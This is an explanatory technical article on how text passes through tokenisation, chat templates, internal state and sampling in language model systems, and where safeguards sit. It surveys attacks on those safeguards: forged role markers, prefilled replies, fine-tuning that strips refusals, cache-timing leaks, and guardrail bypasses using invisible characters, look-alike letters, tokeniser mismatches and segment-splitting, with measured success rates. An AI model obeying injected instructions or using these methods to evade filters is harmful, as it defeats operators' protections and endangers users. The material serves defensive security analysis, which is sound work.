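# Security boundaries between text, tokens and internal state in language model systems

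## The stages between a typed request and a model's reply

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of numbers standing for pieces of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. A chatbot or coding assistant is a larger system built around such a model. Other software in the system receives the user's typing, adds the operator's instructions, turns everything into numbers, runs the model repeatedly to produce a reply, and turns the reply's numbers back into text. Operators place safeguards in this process to stop some requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

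A security boundary is a point where data passes between parties or components with different levels of trust, and where some rule ought to hold. In a language model system, the data changes form at nearly every such point. It starts as characters at the text layer, becomes a sequence of vocabulary numbers (token IDs) at the token layer, then becomes internal state (the numbers the model computes while processing tokens), and ends as characters again. Most safeguards inspect only one of these forms.

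The example here is the question "What is 2 + 2?", sent to gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI also published their tokeniser and message format, so an outsider can follow every stage. The sizes given are for the larger model and come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In the table, the provider runs the model as a service and the developer builds an application on it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division. A company that runs the weights on its own machines is both provider and developer.

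| Stage | Goes in | Comes out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character decoding | Bytes | Unicode characters | The user picks the bytes; the developer's software decodes them |
| Chat template | Separate messages | One sequence with role markers | The developer supplies the messages; the provider usually applies the template |
| Tokenisation | Characters | Token IDs | The model's maker fixes the vocabulary; the provider runs the tokeniser |
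| Embedding and layers | Token IDs | Activations, keys and values | The maker trains the weights; the provider runs them |
| Prediction | Activations at the last position | Logits, then probabilities | The same |
| Sampling | Probabilities | One token ID | The provider, often with settings from the developer |
| Decoding the reply | Token IDs | Characters and tool calls | The provider, then the developer |

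### From bytes to one marked sequence

The user's device sends bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Nearly all web pages (98%, according to Fijalkow's lecture slides *Large Language Models*) use UTF-8, which encodes each character in a varying number of bytes. A digit or an unaccented English letter takes one byte, "é" usually takes two and most emoji take four. The sample question has 14 characters and takes 14 bytes. Correct decoding loses no information. Some systems then normalise the text, replacing variant forms of a character with one standard form, so later components receive no record of which variant the user typed.

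A chat template is a set of rules for joining messages from several parties into the single sequence that the model accepts. In the format for gpt-oss, which OpenAI calls harmony, each message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to roles in that order. For each message, the template writes a start marker, the role's name, a second marker, the content and an end marker. After the sample question, it adds another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

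These markers are reserved tokens, token IDs set aside to mark structure. In harmony, 200006 opens a message, 200008 introduces its content and 200007 closes it. Before this stage, the application keeps each author's words in a separate field. Afterwards, the only record of who wrote what is a few marker tokens in the same sequence as the words, and the model uses them to tell authors apart only as far as it has been trained to. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a provider's formatting mistakes in the prompt can cause cascading errors in generation, and at the least make tool calls worse.

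### Byte-pair encoding

The tokeniser splits the characters into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models use some version of byte-pair encoding, which was originally a compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for machine translation systems that preceded language models. Those systems typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no good way to handle any others. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of training text, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats.

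Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, uses a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The first three merges are as follows.

| Merge | Count of the pair | "hugs" becomes | "pun" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + g → ug | 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 | h, ug, s | p, u, n |
| u + n → un | 12 + 4 = 16 | h, ug, s | p, un |
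| h + ug → hug | 10 + 5 = 15 | hug, s | p, un |

The pair "p, u" initially occurs 17 times, more often than "u, n". But five of those occurrences are in "pug", where the first merge has already joined the "u" to the "g", so the second merge joins "u, n" instead. The order of merges is therefore part of the tokeniser. For new text, the tokeniser splits the words into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It splits "bug", which never occurred in the corpus, into "b" and "ug". The resulting sequence is the text's canonical tokenisation, though other sequences of IDs can spell the same text.

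The corpus contains no "m", so this tokeniser would replace the "m" in "mug" with an "unknown" token, and the model would have no information about which letter was there. Byte-level versions avoid this loss by starting from the 256 possible byte values, which can represent any text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens: 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one reserved token for the end of a text. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 entries.

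OpenAI's guide to harmony includes a sample list of 36 token IDs that fits the model's reply to the arithmetic question. The model's reasoning in that reply repeats the question, so the list also shows how the question splits into tokens. "What" is 4827, "is" with the space before it is 382, a lone space is 220, "2" is 17 and "+" with its space is 659. In this list, the question mark shares one token, 16842, with the closing quotation mark that follows it. Numerals also split irregularly. In the example in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), 127 is one token and 677 is two. A byte-level tokeniser loses no text, since the IDs can be decoded to the exact original, but the number 4827 does not by itself show that "What" has four letters.

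Some interfaces let a caller submit token IDs directly, bypassing the tokeniser. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) therefore places this case outside the scope of any tokeniser-level defence.

### Inside the model

Each token ID selects one row, called the token's embedding vector, from a table of learned numbers. In gpt-oss, each vector is 2,880 numbers long and the whole table holds about 579 million numbers. The IDs are arbitrary labels, so the vector is the first representation of a token that reflects anything the model has learned about its use.

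The vectors then pass through 36 layers, each of which revises the vector at every position. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute along the way, and there is a set of them for each layer and each position. Information moves between positions through attention. From the vector at each position, a layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position t with the keys at t and all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values according to those weights. In the standard form, with d as the length of a key:

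weight(t, s) = softmax over s ≤ t of (query_t · key_s / √d)

output_t = sum over s ≤ t of weight(t, s) × value_s

The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. In this way, the last position could draw on the two 2s and the plus sign when the model is about to produce the answer.

Each position uses only itself and the positions before it, so a token's keys and values stay the same as more text is added. Serving software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. For each token, gpt-oss has 512 numbers for keys and 512 for values in each layer, or 36,864 numbers across all layers. Half the layers look back only 128 tokens, so the software can drop their older entries. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel and produces the reply one token at a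 time. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and according to the paper, a long session can take up tens of gigabytes.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this averaging does not blur the input. They prove that in a standard transformer (the type of network that nearly all language models use), with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of giving the same internal state at the last position. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts that gave the same state. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states of one layer, so anyone who obtains those states should count as having the text.

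The proof assumes smooth components, so it does not directly cover gpt-oss, which sends each token to four of 128 sub-networks by a hard choice and stores most of its weights in about four bits each. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions, but finds that the distance between the states of different prompts can shrink substantially with long contexts and coarse rounding of the weights. The states still contain the information, but it is spread over thousands of numbers that no person can read, which complicates any safeguard that works on activations.

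### From scores to text

The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for each of the 201,088 entries in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. If the logits for "4", "5" and "four" after "2 + 2 =" and a space were 8, 3 and 2, and all others were negligible, the probabilities would be about 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. The software then samples one token according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. This step discards more information than any other, because only the chosen token's ID goes forward. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the leading candidates, but many return only text.

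The software appends the chosen ID to the sequence, runs the model again, and repeats these steps until the model produces a reserved token that signals the end. Decoding looks up the bytes for each ID and joins them into characters, which removes the token boundaries. It also separates the answer from the rest of the output. Of the 36 IDs in OpenAI's sample, seven are reserved tokens, three are labels, eighteen are reasoning that the application should keep hidden, and eight spell "2 + 2 = 4." for the user. OpenAI warns that it did not train the hidden part to the same safety standard as the answer. When the user asks a second question, the software normally drops the old reasoning and replaces the final stop token with an ordinary end marker, so the history the model receives differs from what it generated.

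A model can also use its reply to request an action. When a user asks about the weather, for example, gpt-oss can write a function name and a city, then emit a reserved token that stops generation. Code outside the model reads the request, calls the weather service and adds the result to the sequence as a tool message.

### Where the safeguards stand

The first safeguard is usually an input filter, which checks the request's characters using rules or a classifier before the protected model (the one that answers the user) receives the request. A guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests or replies, can do the same job more flexibly. It has its own template and tokeniser, and its output may need to be converted into a label. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), the guard model writes its assessment as free text, and a pattern-matching program extracts "safe", "unsafe"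 or "controversial" from it.

Safety training works inside the protected model, adjusting its weights so that it refuses certain requests and ranks instructions by role. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way, but according to the model card, developers may need extra safeguards to match the system-level protections around OpenAI's hosted models. An activation probe also works inside the model. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability of harm.

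An output filter checks only the reply, while an exchange classifier checks the reply together with the request that led to it. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) uses the guard model Llama Guard 3 to check finished replies, whereas *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic whose exchange classifier checks tokens in batches as the model generates them. The last stage limits the use of tools. For example, the code that carries out function calls can allow weather lookups but require a person's approval before it sends an e-mail.

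### Two error rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed under a stated criterion. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard flags. If six of 100 attack attempts on a complete system produce a reply that meets the criterion for harm, the attack success rate is 6%. If the system also flags 20 of 10,000 harmless requests, its false positive rate is 0.2%.

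A safeguard that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless requests would produce 2,000 wrong flags a day on a service that receives a million such requests. If the service also received 100 attacks that day and the safeguard caught every one, only about one flag in 21 would point to an attack. Operators therefore try to lower the rate even by fractions of a percent. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests per million, while its predecessor flagged 0.38%, or 3,800 per million. These are shares of all traffic, so they include any requests that were correctly flagged.

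An attack success rate depends on how the study defines success. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of safeguards for Bangla, scores replies with fixed rules that detect refusal or redirection phrases. Cunningham and colleagues instead grade how much harmful detail a reply contains, and count it as harmful if it earns at least half the score of an unprotected model's reply. The two studies' attack success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

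### A check is valid for the form it inspected

An input filter checks a string of characters, but the model operates on token IDs and then on activations. The filter's approval remains valid for these only if each conversion preserves the property the filter checked. A conversion can lose that property even when every component works correctly.

Conventional software has long had this problem. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that accepts a file path if it begins with the name of a permitted folder, before working out where the path leads. A path can start with that name and then step back up to the parent folder, so it passes the check but ends outside the permitted area. *HTTP Request Smuggling in 2020* (Klein, 2020) describes a related fault involving two programs. An intermediary and a web server receive the same stream of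 bytes but divide it into requests at different places, so a request can pass the intermediary hidden inside another.

MITRE recommends converting input to the form the application uses internally before checking it. A language model's filter can partly do this by checking the normalised text or the token IDs. Doing it fully is harder because the model is the last program to interpret the request, and nobody has written down its rules of interpretation. *Broken-Token* (2025) starts from the observation that models can follow instructions in a cipher or other encoding that their filters fail to recognise. The model then decodes the message in its activations, after every check on the request's text has finished. To decode the message first, a filter would have to know the encoding or be able to work it out as well as the model can.

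## What attackers can reach, and how attacks are classified

An attacker's options depend on where their data enters the system and on what the system sends back. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four capabilities: controlling training data, sending queries, changing documents that the model will take in, and changing the model itself. It classifies attackers' knowledge separately, since someone who can only send queries may still know a great deal about the model.

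### From a chat window to the weights

An attacker who can only type into a chat faces every safeguard in the system: the input filter, safety training, any activation probe, the checks on the reply and the limits on tools. The attacker has to find words that each of these allows or misclassifies.

An attacker can also put text in a web page, an e-mail or a tool's response and wait for an application to retrieve it. A filter that checks only the user's message never receives this text. Later safeguards still apply, but the attack is harder for output filters to detect because the resulting action, such as sending a file, may be harmless in itself but not what the user wanted. The attacker also needs to control only a small part of the document collection. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting five texts per question in a knowledge base of millions of documents changed the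 answer about 90% of the time. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injected instructions.

Some interfaces accept token IDs, which bypass the tokeniser and any normalisation before it, and some let the caller write the opening words of the model's reply. The provider can decode submitted IDs and run a text filter on the result, but the filter receives no token boundaries. Supplying the start of the reply makes safety training less effective, because a refusal normally comes in the part the caller has already written. An output filter still works if it checks the whole reply, including the supplied words. Zhou and colleagues report that attacks combining a supplied opening with other simple methods succeeded almost every time on many safety-trained models.

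An interface that returns probabilities reveals information that text filters don't examine. Researchers used such output to recover one layer of weights from OpenAI production models for less than $20, and others reconstructed hidden prompts from next-token probabilities. Providers later restricted the features that the weight recovery relied on. Apart from such restrictions, the main obstacle to these attacks is a limit on the number of queries.

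Attackers who observe timing or traffic may never send anything objectionable for a content filter to catch. Some share a server with the victim and measure how quickly the server answers, while others watch encrypted traffic. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of assistants that sent each token in its own encrypted packet, so packet lengths revealed token lengths. A model trained on those lengths reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Only the serving and network software can prevent such leaks.

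An attacker who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine, without the provider's filters, probes or output checks. The only remaining defense is the model's safety training, which further training can remove. A fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a hosted model on their own examples, gives attackers some of the same power. In one experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The provider can screen uploaded examples, but researchers have gotten harmful ones through by encoding them. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can also develop an input on an open model and then use it on a closed model they can only query.

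### A map of the whole service

Zhou and colleagues put these attackers into a single model of a hosted service. They divide the service into model supply (training data, weights and customisation), the inference runtime that executes requests, the interface that authenticates and bills callers, context assembly by the developer's application, and the output and its later uses. Five trust boundaries separate the parties.

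| Boundary | Parties on either side | Attackers who cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Client and interface | Caller and provider | Query-only users, customers who fine-tune, observers of network traffic |
| Between tenants | Customers who share a server | Observers of timing |
| Within the context | Developer, user and third-party content | Query-only users, authors of injected content |
| Customer and provider | Customer and the provider or a reseller | A dishonest provider or reseller |
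| Supply chain | Provider and its suppliers | Suppliers of tampered data, weights or software |

The table contains six classes of adversary, counting network and timing observers as one. A single application can face several of them. In the paper's example, an application faces three attacks that a filter on user messages would not stop. Instructions in a web page enter the application's context, and the application then sends that context to the attacker. Meanwhile, another customer infers the system prompt from cache timing, and a reseller substitutes a cheaper model and overstates the token count.

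The researchers started from 2,316 database records and ended with 120 studies: 52 of attacks, 50 of defences and 18 of measurements or benchmarks. Query-only users appear in 65 of the studies. Timing and traffic observers appear in four attack or measurement studies and one defence. Jailbreaks, prompt injection and other attacks on the model's behaviour account for 44.2% of the studies. Their true share is probably no lower, because the researchers included only a representative sample of that literature. The counts reflect research effort, so an attack with few studies may still be common or damaging.

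The map divides the system by who runs each part, and it has no boundary between characters and token IDs. If one provider runs both the filter and the tokeniser, the two can interpret a request differently without any data passing between separate parties. The map would show this failure only as a client's attack on the interface.

### The boundary inside the context

Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that current models have no enforcement point at the boundary between developer, user and third-party text, because all three are tokens in the same sequence. An enforcement point is a place where a component applies a rule and can block what breaks it. Parameterised queries give databases such a point, because the program sends its command and the user's values separately, and the database never executes a value as a command. According to the software company Respan, the current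 OWASP guidance on prompt injection, discussed below, acknowledges that language models have no clean equivalent.

The attention formula in the previous section supports the claim because it has a hard rule about the order of tokens but none about who wrote them. It computes attention weights the same way for a sentence from a web page and a sentence from the developer. Training on role markers can make a model strongly favour the developer's words, but it does not guarantee that the web page's words have no influence. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes researchers who describe role boundaries as continuous and expect "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception.

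Even perfectly reliable role markers would not separate a user's request from text quoted in the same message. When a user pastes in an e-mail and asks for a summary, the request and the e-mail sit between the same pair of markers. Damianakis and Psounis compare vendors' rules and classify a user's message as having medium authority, but text quoted inside it as having none.

The claim applies to models themselves, but software around a model can still enforce the boundary. In the CaMeL design, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and an interpreter runs it. A second model reads untrusted documents but cannot choose tools. An instruction in a document may distort a summary, but it cannot change which tools the program calls. This makes the design less flexible, since it cannot express a task in which the document has to determine the next step. Damianakis and Psounis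 add that even the strongest designs of this kind leave the confusion inside the model unchanged.

### Three public taxonomies and three faults

Security teams usually record a fault under a category from a public list. Three faults, each at a different point in the system, show how well the main lists fit. The first is altered segmentation, where the token sequence spells the same text but differs from the canonical tokenisation. The second is a forged role marker, which is content that the model receives as if the chat template had written it. Willison (2024) pointed out that many implementations fail to guard against this. The third is a wrongly reused cache entry, where a server gives a request keys and values that the request should not have received.

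Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models mainly by what the attacker wants to violate (availability, integrity, privacy or restrictions on misuse) and then by the capability the attacker needs. Prompt injection therefore appears under all four. The current edition of the taxonomy, from March 2025, also describes techniques that alter a request's form, such as ciphers and "token smuggling". Despite its name, token smuggling works on text, by splitting sensitive words into pieces.

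OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for language model applications. The August 2026 edition combined expert judgement with data from thousands of incidents (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection came first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection by its effect, as input that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. The edition also broadened "system prompt leakage" into "hidden context exposure", which covers any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

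ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, which also maintains the list of software weaknesses cited earlier. It pairs tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, with techniques, which are the methods used to reach them. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 version, with more added in February 2026. Since September 2025, the data have included the level of evidence for each technique, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE (2026) has since worked on playbooks that let defenders rehearse attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

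The table gives the nearest category for each fault. It also includes the map of model services and PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis propose.

| Scheme | Altered segmentation | Forged role marker | Wrongly reused cache entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Direct prompting attack | Direct or indirect prompt injection | Out of scope if accidental; privacy compromise if an attacker exploits it |
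| OWASP | Prompt injection, if behaviour changes | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure or hidden context exposure, if data leaks |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak or LLM Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection | LLM Data Leakage, if data leaks |
| PIAtlas | No separate class | Structural spoofing | Out of scope |
| Zhou and colleagues | Client and interface | Within the context | Between tenants, if the entry came from another customer |

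The NIST index of attacks on generative models has no entry for tokenisers, chat templates or caches. It records attackers' aims, capabilities and techniques, but none of these identifies the layer at fault. The ten OWASP names are mostly risks or consequences, and none refers to tokenisers, chat templates or caches either, though the guidance under a name can discuss a cause that the name leaves out. ATLAS classifies attacks by both aim and method. The ATLAS entries in the table come from eight techniques that Zhou and colleagues matched to their own security goals, so the rest of ATLAS may contain a narrower entry.

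Only PIAtlas has a specific class for the forged marker, because it sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. PIAtlas is less useful for altered segmentation. Damianakis and Psounis formally define an injection as a sequence of tokens, but their corpus of 444,498 attack instructions contains only text, so two segmentations of the same words would receive the same label. The service map fits the cache fault best because it has a boundary between tenants and a class for cache and scheduling leaks.

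These differences affect how the fault should be repaired. A team that records altered segmentation as "prompt injection" may add another text filter, even though the filter would receive the same characters as before. Narrowly defined, "prompt injection" means instructions in content that the model should treat as data, but the NIST and OWASP definitions also cover a user who overrides the developer. Under these broader definitions, getting a translation tool to write code is an injection but not a jailbreak, since it breaks only the application's rules. A harmful request to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak but not an injection, since there are no application instructions to override.

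### Who can repair each layer

A more useful record for repairs would state which assumption failed and who controls the component that relied on it.

| Layer | Access the attacker needs | Assumption that fails | Responsible defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, from the user | A chat window | The filter and the model interpret the characters alike | Whoever runs the filter |
| Text, from third parties | A page, file or tool response that the application reads | The model treats retrieved text as data | The developer, through limits on tools; the model's maker, through training |
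| Tokens, segmentation | An interface that accepts token IDs | The model receives only canonical tokenisations | The provider |
| Tokens, role markers | Message text that the tokeniser can turn into reserved tokens | Only the template writes reserved tokens | Whoever runs the template and tokeniser |
| Tokens, the reply | An interface that accepts a partly written reply | The model wrote the start of its own reply | The provider |
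| Probabilities | An interface that returns them | The output reveals no more than its text | The provider |
| Internal state, KV cache | Requests to a shared server and a way to time the answers | One customer's stored state does not affect what another can observe | The provider |
| Weights | A download or a fine-tuning service | Safety training stays in place | The model's maker before release; the provider for fine-tuning |

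A developer who rents a model controls few of these components. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, customers can deploy 20 without the provider's cooperation, all of them built around an unmodified interface. The other 30 require changes to the model or the serving software. For timing leaks, NVIDIA recommends a separate cache for each tenant, which only the server operator can set up. A developer can reduce this exposure by placing a unique session identifier early in each prompt, so fewer requests share the same opening text.

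## When a filter and the model read different text

An input filter has to interpret each request the same way as the model it protects. The two can differ in how they handle lookalike or invisible characters and in how they split text into tokens. The filter may also have a shorter context window than the model, or be unable to decode text that the model understands. Normalizing the characters solves only some of these problems.

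### Several encodings for one character

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, but some characters can be written as more than one sequence of code points. The letter "é" can be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain "e" (U+0065) followed by a combining accent (U+0301). The two look the same on screen, but UTF-8 encodes the first as two bytes and the second as three. A filter that searches for one form of "café" will miss the other.

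The Unicode Consortium defines four normalisation forms. NFD splits characters into a base letter and its marks, while NFC splits and then recombines them. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace "compatibility" variants, such as superscripts and full-width letters, with their plain equivalents.

| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é, one code point | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
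| e + accent | e + accent | é | e + accent | é |
| 2² | 2² | 2² | 22 | 22 |
| Cyrillic а | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC or NFD for recognising strings that should count as equal, and suggests NFKC or NFKD for loose matching. NFKC and NFKD can change the meaning of a text. For example, NFKC turns "What is 2²?" into "What is 22?", so a filter that checks an NFKC copy approves a different question from the one the model receives. A mismatch also occurs if the filter checks the original and a later component normalises it, because the model then receives a string that the filter hasn't checked.

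Lecture slides from Aoyama Gakuin University describe a real account takeover that began with this kind of mismatch. An attacker registered the name "ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ" on a service where someone else already had the name "bigbird". The service's normalisation turned the new name into "BIGBIRD" on the first pass and "bigbird" on the second. The attacker asked for a password reset and took over the older account. A sound procedure would have produced "bigbird" in one pass, and a second pass would have changed nothing.

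MITRE's advice to convert input before checking it therefore applies here too, and the filter must pass the model exactly the string it checked. The filter can also examine other versions, such as an NFKC copy, but only to find more reasons to block.

### What cleaning breaks

None of the four Unicode normalisation forms merges the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", because they are different letters. Nor do the forms remove zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen but still reach the tokeniser. Operators have to handle both cases separately from normalisation, and every treatment damages some legitimate text.

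| Treatment | What it removes or stops | Legitimate text at risk |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | Different encodings of the same character | Code and data that depend on the exact encoding |
| NFKC | Superscripts, full-width and styled letters as well | Exponents and other technical notation |
| Stripping invisible characters | Hidden text, and zero-width characters inside words | Persian spelling, combined emoji, some flags |
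| Replacing look-alikes | Letters borrowed from another script | Ordinary Cyrillic and Greek words |
| Rejecting the request | Anything that breaks the chosen rule | Multilingual messages, unusual emoji, code samples |

Deleting invisible characters can damage legitimate text. Persian writers use a zero-width character to keep certain letters in a word from joining. The astronaut emoji is a person and a rocket with a zero-width joiner between them, so a filter that deletes the joiner leaves two separate pictures. The flags of Scotland and Wales contain invisible tag characters, which can also carry hidden text. Even NFC normalisation can hinder a coding assistant. If a programmer pastes in two strings that look identical and asks why the program treats them as different, NFC may erase the difference that explains it. Library documentation on Code Maven says the W3C, the web's standards body,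 has raised the broader concern that normalisation can remove distinctions users made on purpose. But the documentation also says that nearly all such losses have adequate solutions or come from bugs and missing features in fonts or Unicode software.

Finer rules avoid some of this damage. A draft of the Unicode Consortium's security standard covers how to detect mixed scripts and look-alike strings, and limits where joining characters may appear. A filter can likewise delete a joiner between two English letters but keep it in a Persian word or an emoji. For look-alikes, the standard's method converts each string to a "skeleton", in which similar-looking characters share one form. According to the MetaCPAN documentation for software that implements this method, the skeleton is not intended for display, storage or transmission. A filter can therefore use it as one of its extra copies, but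 should not send it to the model.

For a general chatbot, the least harmful approach is probably to normalize text to NFC, remove invisible characters outside their normal contexts, and use NFKC and skeleton copies only for the filter. Rejecting unusual characters works better in fields such as usernames and order numbers, where few people have a reason to enter them.

### Six guardrails under character changes

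Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested how well six guardrails recognised attacks after changes to the characters. They took 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks from public collections and applied 12 kinds of change, including added accents, look-alike letters, zero-width characters and reversed text. They counted an attempt as successful if the guardrail labelled the changed prompt harmless. They also tried eight techniques that replace or misspell words, mainly the words that most affect the guardrail's verdict.

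The table gives average attack success rates, rounded to whole percentages. A dash means that the study gives no result for that combination.

| Guardrail | Characters, injections | Characters, jailbreaks | Words, injections | Words, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88% | 92% | 15% | 36% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 51% | 95% | 24% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 60% | 63% | 13% |
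| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 73% | 3% | 13% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | – | 73% | – | 65% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | – | 68% | – |

The second version of Protect AI's filter withstood character changes best but missed two thirds of the injections with changed words. Meta's Prompt Guard was instead weak against character changes. A buyer who tested only one kind of change could easily choose a filter that fails on the other.

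Techniques that hide text in invisible characters were among the most effective, and one of them got every prompt past every guardrail. They were also the only character changes that often defeated Protect AI's second version. Most such characters could be stripped out before the text reaches the guardrail. Randomly deleting letters worked least well, succeeding for 27% of injections and 8% of jailbreaks.

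These rates measure only how often prompts got past the guardrails. The success criterion did not require the protected model to comply, and a prompt that gets past the filter does no harm if the model cannot understand it. The rates may also include prompts that a guardrail would have missed unaltered, so the alterations may account for only part of each rate.

### How the guard's tokeniser affects its verdict

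Even when the guard and the model receive identical characters, their tokenisers can split the text differently. Many guards use WordPiece or Unigram tokenisers instead of the byte-pair encoding common in large models. WordPiece takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same for the rest of the word. Unigram gives every piece a probability and chooses the split with the highest product of probabilities.

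Suppose a typing mistake produces "atable", and both vocabularies contain "a", "at", "able" and "table". WordPiece starts with "at", the longest match, and is left with "able". If Unigram's probabilities are 0.02 for "a", 0.001 for "table", 0.005 for "at" and 0.002 for "able", it compares

a + table: 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002

at + able: 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.00001

and keeps "table" whole. A small classifier that has learned what "table" means can still use it. With WordPiece, the same classifier would have to recognise the word from two misleading fragments.

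*TokenBreak* (2025) tested whether attackers could exploit this effect against nine classifiers, one for each combination of three tokeniser families and three tasks (detecting prompt injection, toxic text and spam). Small changes to words succeeded in 12–79% of attempts against the WordPiece classifiers, 2–25% against those using byte-pair encoding, and none against those using Unigram.

Each combination was tested with only one classifier, so the differences could also come from the models or their training. The proposed defence gives better evidence that the tokeniser matters. It runs a Unigram tokeniser first and translates the result into the classifier's own tokens, without retraining the classifier. This reduced the mean attack success rate on the vulnerable classifiers from 33.09% to 12.63%, so the translation seems to fix only part of the problem.

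Other results also suggest that Unigram is not a general cure. Both Protect AI versions in the six-guardrail study are fine-tuned from the same DeBERTa base model, which normally uses a Unigram tokeniser. Character changes defeated one version in 77% of attempts and the other in 20%. Since the two share a tokeniser, the gap probably comes from their training.

Meta changed the tokeniser in the next version of its guard. According to the model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the change resists inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, found that the new design creates a different weakness. The tokeniser removes all spaces before it divides the text, so "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest". The Unigram algorithm then splits the text into the most probable pieces, with no record of where the words ended. In one of Chester's tests,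 "and refuse" became "andre" and "fuse".

Most large open models keep spaces as part of their tokens, so they still receive the original words. Chester wrote prompts that Prompt Guard 2 rated safe but that one of Alibaba's Qwen models understood, though he could not offer a formula that reliably worked on both. In the *TokenBreak* research, Unigram withstood the attack in three classifiers. Chester's result narrows that finding without refuting it, because a different attack can exploit a Unigram tokeniser that discards word boundaries. Meta warns in the guard's model card that attackers may develop inputs specifically to bypass it. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, May 2026) still lists the *TokenBreak* technique as a current threat. Yeung works for HiddenLayer, the security company that developed the technique.

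### Long and encoded requests

Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens at a time, while some of the models it protects accept 400,000 or more. If the filter discards everything after its limit, the model receives text that no filter has checked. Meta recommends dividing longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. The highest segment score then typically becomes the score for the whole request.

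A filter that scans a document one segment at a time covers every word but misses connections between segments. Suppose page 1 gives the number of a luggage locker and page 40 gives its code. Neither page alone is enough to open the locker, but the whole document is. Overlapping segments help when a sentence crosses a boundary, but not when the related details are many pages apart. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can exploit this gap to get instructions past several widely used guards while the protected model still interprets them correctly.

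Segmentation also produces more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it would flag about 4% of harmless requests that are 20 segments long and 79% of those that are 782 segments long (400,000 tokens). Real errors are not independent, so the actual rates would differ, but the operator may still have to raise the threshold for long inputs and miss more attacks. The operator could instead use a guard with a longer context, which costs more to run, or limit requests to a length that the guard can handle whole, which rules out some legitimate uses.

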